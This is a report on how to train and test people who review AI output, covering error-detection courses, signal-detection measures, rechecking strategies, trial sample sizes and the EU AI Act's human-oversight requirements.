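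### Teaching people a model's weak spots

A course could describe an AI's weaknesses instead of leaving people to discover them. A team led by Hussein Mozannar tried this in 2023, using automatically generated descriptions of where GPT-3.5-turbo, a now outdated language model, did well or badly on multiple-choice exam questions. People who learned the descriptions did not answer more questions correctly with the model's help.

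Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, thought the measure might be at fault, because someone may realise that a model will fail on a question and still not know the answer. They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them Mozannar's descriptions, and asked about the same questions again. People's ability to anticipate the model's failures improved in 18 cases out of 20, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

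This measure suits reviewers better, since rejecting a wrong output is useful even if the reviewer can't correct it. But participants decided whether to use the model before it had answered, so they had no output to inspect. The study also had no control group, and participants may have improved partly because they saw the same questions twice. They could also answer "uncertain". If that counted as a wrong answer, some of the improvement could have come from participants becoming more willing to commit to an answer.

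The lessons also misled people on some subjects.

| Subject of the question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Each subject had few questions, so these figures are rough. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. A reviewer who has learned that a model is bad at arithmetic could make the same mistake by distrusting every output that contains a number.

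Lists of weak spots also go out of date. The researchers looked for types of school mathematics problem on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%, so someone who had learned that weak spot would have no warning of the other 89% of its errors. Sorting the problems differently might reveal other patterns, but as models improve, the remaining errors may be too scattered for a short list to cover.

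### Practice at finding errors in text and code

Training on the content itself seems the most direct approach, but the available studies do not test whether it works. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course who described a task to an AI and received code. Whenever the code was correct, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small, realistic bug, which the students then had to repair.

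Students were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, when the code contained a planted bug than when the AI had failed on its own. Many said afterwards that the exercise was useful practice in reviewing code and had made them more careful to verify it.

However, the students did not have to work out that the code was faulty, because the system ran it and showed them a failed test. They practised locating and fixing a fault, which is only part of a reviewer's job. Nearly every program they saw was also faulty, so assuming that a program was faulty was almost always right. The study did not test whether they later caught more bugs without failed tests, or whether they became more likely to reject correct code.

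*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested whether people could detect AI authorship, not errors. In the study, 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and chose which one a person had written. Those who got immediate feedback became more accurate and better calibrated than those who got feedback only at the end. Many participants had started with false ideas about AI writing, such as expecting a stiff style, and feedback helped correct these ideas.

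Reviewers may hold equally false ideas about what AI errors look like, and feedback might correct those too. But reviewers usually already know that an AI wrote the text, and the features that reveal AI authorship don't show whether the claims are true.

### A parallel from misinformation training

Research on fake news shows how training can seem to improve error detection when it has only changed people's threshold for calling something false. The online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are meant to make players harder to fool by teaching them manipulation techniques. In most studies of these games, people rated true and false news items before and after playing, and a control group played an unrelated game.

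Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed these studies with ROC curves in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. The games made players more inclined to call any item false, but did not improve their ability to tell true items from false ones when the two were comparable.

A course on how AI goes wrong could easily have the same effect. If it consists mainly of striking examples of AI mistakes, people may leave it more suspicious of all AI output. A test made up only of flawed outputs would then make the course look successful.

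Supporters of the games have responded by adding exercises that give players feedback. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found that people got better at telling true items from false ones when the games came with these exercises. But *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review of such games, notes that researchers still disagree about whether the games improve discernment or increase scepticism of all news.

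Judging a headline is different from checking a contract or a program, so neither result settles what would happen with AI output. But together they suggest that a course on AI errors should include practice on both flawed and sound outputs, with feedback on each.

### How AI errors differ from bad forecasts and missed diagnoses

A reviewer who doubts an AI output can often check it against a source document or by running the code, whereas a forecaster can't look up next year's election result and can only express doubt by stating a more cautious probability. Doubt is therefore most useful to a reviewer for choosing what to check, and being 10 points less confident about everything doesn't help with that choice.

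AI errors may also show fewer outward signs than diseases, which often cause symptoms that doctors learn to recognise. A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes such errors as "plausible falsehoods". In one example, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates on three attempts, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. Each date would have looked credible by itself. Asking the question again would have exposed the problem, but courses in forecasting and medicine have little reason to teach this check.

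An AI's errors are harder to learn because it does so many kinds of task. A radiologist reads thousands of similar images, while a reviewer may check a model's summary of a lease and then its spreadsheet formulas. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that language models' versatility and complex output complicate the usual ways of measuring and reducing overreliance. A long report can also be right in 40 places and wrong in one, so a reviewer needs to know which sentence to doubt. By contrast, each trial in the experiments on dots, photographs and incomes involved a single answer.

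A very accurate AI may also weaken the habit of checking. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven datasets on clinicians working with AI. They describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct an AI less when it has a large advantage over them. A reviewer might finish a course with good habits and lose them after weeks of finding no errors.

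### What could still carry over

Knowledge of the subject has the best chance of carrying over. The interns who learned to read chest X-rays from explained cases could use the same knowledge to check an AI's report, because they can still look at the X-ray. This near transfer would fit Stone and Opel's finding that teaching people about a subject improves their discrimination. It isn't certain, though, because some participants in the heart-sound experiment must have had the right answer and given it up after seeing the AI's.

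The habit of looking for reasons an answer might be wrong could carry over more widely, since it doesn't depend on the subject. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues adapted the premortem, which some forecasting courses teach. Before stating their confidence in an income prediction, participants had to say which facts favoured the opposite answer and why their own might be wrong. They were more accurate and better calibrated than a control group, but found the task more demanding.

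A reviewer could ask similar questions about an AI's answer, but the experiment did not involve an AI. The program also required participants to answer the questions for every prediction, so the experiment did not test whether they would keep asking them without being prompted, as a course would need them to.

Base-rate thinking, the forecaster's habit of starting from how often similar events have happened, could help too. A reviewer can ask how often this model has been wrong on this kind of task. Suppose an odd-looking figure is five times as common in flawed outputs as in sound ones. An output with such a figure has a 68% chance of being flawed if 30% of all outputs are flawed, but a 21% chance if 5% are.

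This habit would improve a reviewer's threshold without improving d', and the threshold can matter a lot. Campagner and colleagues show that a person and an AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only if the person changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The confidence experiment had two possible answers, so rejecting one meant choosing the other. By the end of training, people with the standard AI rejected 82% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

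| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Wrong answers corrected, per 1,000 | Right answers spoiled, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 410 | 50 |
| 5% | 41 | 95 |

If these people moved to an AI that was wrong 5% of the time and kept rejecting answers at the same rates, they would do more harm than good, at least if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. A reviewer used to thinking about base rates would know to demand stronger evidence before rejecting an answer. That reviewer would still need someone to measure the new AI's error rate, and to measure it again whenever the model or the work changed.

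## Choosing a remedy and testing whether it worked

Two reviewers can let the same number of errors through for different reasons, so a course that helps one may do nothing for the other. Their test results can indicate what each needs.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Test result | What may help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Low d' | Better evidence, better tools or more knowledge of the subject | Warnings to be careful |
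| Good d', but c far from the best criterion | Information about prevalence and costs, or feedback on a suitable mix of cases | More teaching about the subject |
| Stated probabilities too extreme or too cautious | Feedback on calibration, or a statistical correction | Learning only whether each answer was right |
| Low metacognitive sensitivity | Choosing decisions to recheck by something other than the reviewer's confidence | Correcting the stated probabilities |

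It makes sense to start with d', because the best criterion depends on it and M-ratio is unreliable when d' is low.

A low d' can have several causes. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, which suggests a way to find the cause. Reviewers could judge some outputs as usual, others with the source documents attached, and others with the relevant passage in those documents also marked. Sound outputs need marked passages too, or reviewers could identify the flawed ones from the marks alone. If d' rises when reviewers get the sources, they lacked information. If it rises only when the passage is marked, they had the information but didn't find it, so a better display or more time may help. If they still can't tell flawed outputs from sound ones, they need more expertise or a clearer standard for what counts as an error.

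*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance on AI as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict for them. The same reviewer can therefore be over-reliant in one job and too suspicious in another. For example, at 5% prevalence, Reviewer B rejects too little if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but too much if the two mistakes are equally bad.

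Telling B about prevalence and the consequences of errors is easy, but it may not work. The one-hour course that gave radiologists this kind of information did not reduce their recalls, whereas feedback on individual images shifted the threshold of people labelling blood cells. An organisation can also ask the reviewer for a probability and have software apply the threshold.

That only works if the probabilities are accurate, but software can correct inaccurate ones too. Suppose a reviewer learns to state accurate probabilities on a test where half the outputs are flawed, then moves to work where 5% are. The odds that an output is flawed are now 19 times lower. When the reviewer says 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, the true odds are 4 to 19, or about 17%. Software can correct every probability the reviewer states by dividing the odds by 19, as long as the reviewer hasn't already started to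 allow for the lower prevalence.

Human review may also not be worth having in its current form. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether a company's AI agents are ready for use, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

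### What confidence is worth when choosing decisions to recheck

Reviewers C and D each made 50 wrong decisions in 200. If the organisation can recheck 60 decisions by each reviewer, it can choose C's 60 low-confidence decisions, which include 30 mistakes. D had low confidence in only 4 decisions, so the organisation would have to choose the other 56 at random and would recheck about 15 mistakes, the same as if it had chosen all 60 at random.

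The difference is even larger when we account for the second reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the second reviewer is right 75% of the time, judges each output without seeing the first decision, and has the final say.

| Decisions rechecked | Right before | Right after | Right overall, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's 60 low-confidence decisions | 30 | 45 | 165 |
| 60 of D's decisions, chosen almost at random | 45 | 45 | 150 |

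Rechecking D's decisions doesn't improve accuracy, because it replaces decisions that are right 75% of the time with others that are right just as often. Random rechecks would help only if the second reviewer were better or the two reviewers discussed their disagreements. C's figures are probably optimistic, since outputs that puzzle C may puzzle the second reviewer too. If the second reviewer is right about only 60% of these outputs, the gain shrinks from 15 decisions to 6.

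Rechecking the outputs C accepted with low confidence also finds fewer mistakes per recheck when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of the outputs C reviews are flawed, and C judges them and rates confidence as before. Out of 2,000 outputs, C accepts 1,450, including 25 flawed ones. The 300 acceptances with low confidence include 15 of those 25 misses, while 300 acceptances chosen at random would include about 5. Confidence is still a useful guide, but only one recheck in 20 finds a miss, compared with one in two on the test.

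For D, the organisation needs another signal, such as an automated checker that also accepts or rejects each output. If the checker is right 75% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to D's, it will disagree with D about 75 times, and D will be wrong in half of those cases. Rechecking 60 of the disagreements would then cover about 30 of D's mistakes, as many as using C's confidence would.

The benefit depends on the checker making different mistakes from D. If each made 50 mistakes and 40 were the same, they would disagree on only 20 cases. Rechecking those cases and 40 others chosen at random would cover about 19 of D's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that combining human and AI judgements relies on the two making different kinds of errors, and that it is unclear whether the benefit extends to all kinds of tasks.

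D should also decide before seeing the checker's answer, or D may adopt it and the disagreements will disappear. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly argues for combining independent judgements instead of giving people an AI's advice.

A checker that flags nearly everything is little use for choosing what to recheck, even if it catches many errors. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), an AI grader checked answers to medical questions for several kinds of error. It flagged a "failure to seek information" in about 45% of 500 answers to which the researchers had added no error. Some of those answers may have had that fault, but an organisation that escalated every such flag would recheck almost half of its output.

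### When a less accurate AI helps people more

An AI's own confidence can also show people which of its answers to doubt. In *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) modelled how much this helps. (Chen and colleagues' restaurant study is a different paper with the same main title.) In the simplest version of the model, a person is right with probability h on every question, and an AI is right with probability θ. On a log-odds scale, the AI's confidence follows one bell curve when the AI is right and another when it is wrong, with centres d standard deviations apart.

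An ideal decision-maker follows the AI when its confidence is high enough that it is more likely to be right than they are, and otherwise keeps their own answer. Their accuracy is then

$$h\,[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)] + \theta\,[1-\Phi(r)], \qquad r = \frac{\ln\frac{h}{1-h} - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

The first square brackets contain the share of questions on which the person keeps their own answer, and they get a fraction h of those right. The last term is the share on which they follow the AI and the AI is right.

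Li and Steyvers tested the model on 110 people, who watched animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. After answering, each person saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the right one. Each of the five AIs advised 21–23 people. The AUC in the table measures the AI's metacognitive sensitivity. The last column applies the formula to each group's unaided accuracy.

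| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People alone | People with the AI | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI in the bottom row was no more accurate than the people it helped, but they did better with it than others did with three of the more accurate AIs. Its confidence almost always showed when it was wrong, so people could use its right answers and rely on their own judgement for the rest.

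This advantage disappears if the person can only guess, because they should then always follow the AI, so only its accuracy matters. The advantage may also be smaller in practice, because an AUC of 0.99 is exceptionally high and the participants had 100 trials with feedback to learn what the AI's confidence meant. Organisations may also seldom face such a stark choice between accuracy and informative confidence. Across 102 variants of older open language models, accuracy on a reading test correlated at 0.84 with AUC, so the more accurate models usually had more informative confidence.

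Where there is a choice, the AI's AUC deserves more weight than its calibration. Li and Steyvers point out that a statistical correction can often fix calibration afterwards, while improving metacognitive sensitivity, which AUC measures, typically requires changes to the AI's design or training.

### A fair trial of training

An organisation that buys a course for its reviewers should randomly choose who takes it first and use the others as a control group, who can take it later. Until then, both groups should judge the same practice outputs, use the same confidence scale and earn the same rewards, because new rewards and a changed scale may explain the apparent success of one earlier training experiment.

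Both groups need a test before the course and another after it, with different outputs in each. One set may be easier, so half of each group should start with one set and half with the other. Both sets should mix hard and easy outputs. Otherwise, a course that only lowers confidence could appear to improve calibration in general.

A third test a few months after the course can show whether the benefit lasts. It should use outputs from whichever AI the reviewers are checking by then. Equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs work for measuring d', but the criterion needs a separate check at normal prevalence, through planted errors or a random audit.

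The results should give d', c, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity separately, because a single score can hide a change for the worse.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) met some of these standards. The researchers showed 32 American intelligence analysts 40 images, gave them a 30-minute lesson on the signs of AI-generated pictures, and showed them 40 more. Half of the images were real. The researchers randomly assigned which of two sets each analyst saw first, so they could compare accuracy on the same images before and after the lesson.

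Overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4) from 72%. Accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points, which implies a rise of about 4 points on AI-generated ones. A change in threshold alone would have raised accuracy on one type of image and lowered it on the other, so the analysts seem to have become better at telling the two apart. This is encouraging because earlier lessons of this kind had often made people more suspicious of real images. In one study that Kamali and colleagues describe, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on AI-generated faces but fell by 5 points on real ones.

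However, every analyst took the lesson between the two tests, so the design can't separate the lesson's effect from that of practice on the first 40 images. A comparison group that spent the half hour on something else would have made this possible. The second test also immediately followed the lesson, and a few of its images had appeared there, although the researchers repeated the analysis without them. Like the Czech study of AI-written text, this one tested whether people could recognise AI output, not whether they could find errors in it.

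### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial compares the average change in d' between a trained group and a control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where σ is the standard deviation of individual changes. If δ is 0.3 and σ is 0.5, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.25/0.09, or about 44. A gain of 0.3 is worth having. It would raise Reviewer B's hit rate from 60% to 71% with no extra false alarms.

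Much of σ is measurement error. With 50 flawed and 50 sound outputs, the standard error of Reviewer A's d' is 0.30, so the difference between two such tests has a standard deviation of 0.42 even if A's ability doesn't change. A σ of 0.5 therefore allows for true changes with a standard deviation of about 0.26. If that standard deviation stays the same, a longer test reduces the number of people needed because it reduces measurement error.

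| Flawed outputs per test | Sound outputs per test | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 125 |
| 50 | 50 | 44 |
| 100 | 100 | 28 |
| 200 | 200 | 20 |

Detecting half the gain takes four times as many people, about 175 per group with the 50-and-50 test. If a fifth of participants miss the delayed test, the organisation must start with 55 per group to finish with 44.

Training whole teams together also raises the number of people needed, because colleagues influence one another. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' changes, each group needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many people, or about 75.

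Metacognitive sensitivity is harder to test than d'. The area under the second-order ROC curve rises with skill, so a course that raised d' by 0.3 should raise the area by roughly 0.04 even if it taught people nothing about judging their own decisions. M-ratio largely avoids this problem but is much noisier. A trial designed to detect a change in d' could therefore easily miss a useful change in M-ratio, and a null result would be weak evidence of no effect unless the confidence interval were narrow.

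Few organisations can spare 88 reviewers for a trial. Several could run the trial together, or an organisation could test a change to the display instead of a training course. A display test usually needs fewer reviewers because each one can use both displays, in random order, so stable differences between reviewers don't affect the comparison.

### Testing oversight that the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output) and override that output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) explains that Article 26(2) calls on the organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training,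 authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, gives the current dates, set by a 2026 amendment. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk uses, including scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan.

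One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Once the EU has officially published a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. By October 2026 only one was out, on quality management. In Germany, the standards institute DIN published the draft on human oversight, part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was open for public comment until 7 October. The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias.

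*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance. An auditor can go through a checklist, asking for example whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias. This takes little effort, but an overseer who misses every error could still pass. The auditor can instead test whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that such tests need time and expertise, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. They suggest combining the two, for instance by running a test when the checklist gives no clear answer.

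AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, already recommends a test of this kind. Its non-binding guide to human oversight (2025) proposes a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one example, an AI suggests an unsuitable insulin dose. The doctor has to notice it, mark it as wrong and give the correct dose, so the exercise tests action as well as detection.

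AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because they could cause harm in real use. Such a test can measure d', but overseers who know they are being tested may reject more readily than they do at work. A random audit of the outputs they accept at work would show which errors they let through there, without adding new ones.

Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate, so a company would have to choose one and defend it. Suppose it wants to show with 95% confidence that an overseer catches at least 90% of errors like those in the test. The overseer would have to catch all 29 errors in a test with 29, or at least 45 in a test with 46. The company would also need to set a limit on false alarms.

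Tests could also show whether a second overseer adds protection. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them, like Reviewer B, catches 60% of wrong matches. If their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. If they miss the same ones, they will still catch only 60%. Giving both people the same planted errors would show how much their misses overlap.

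Langer, Lazar and Baum also ask how often companies should repeat such tests, for example after a system update or a change of staff. An update is a strong reason to repeat them, because it can change both the overseers' d' and the best criterion.
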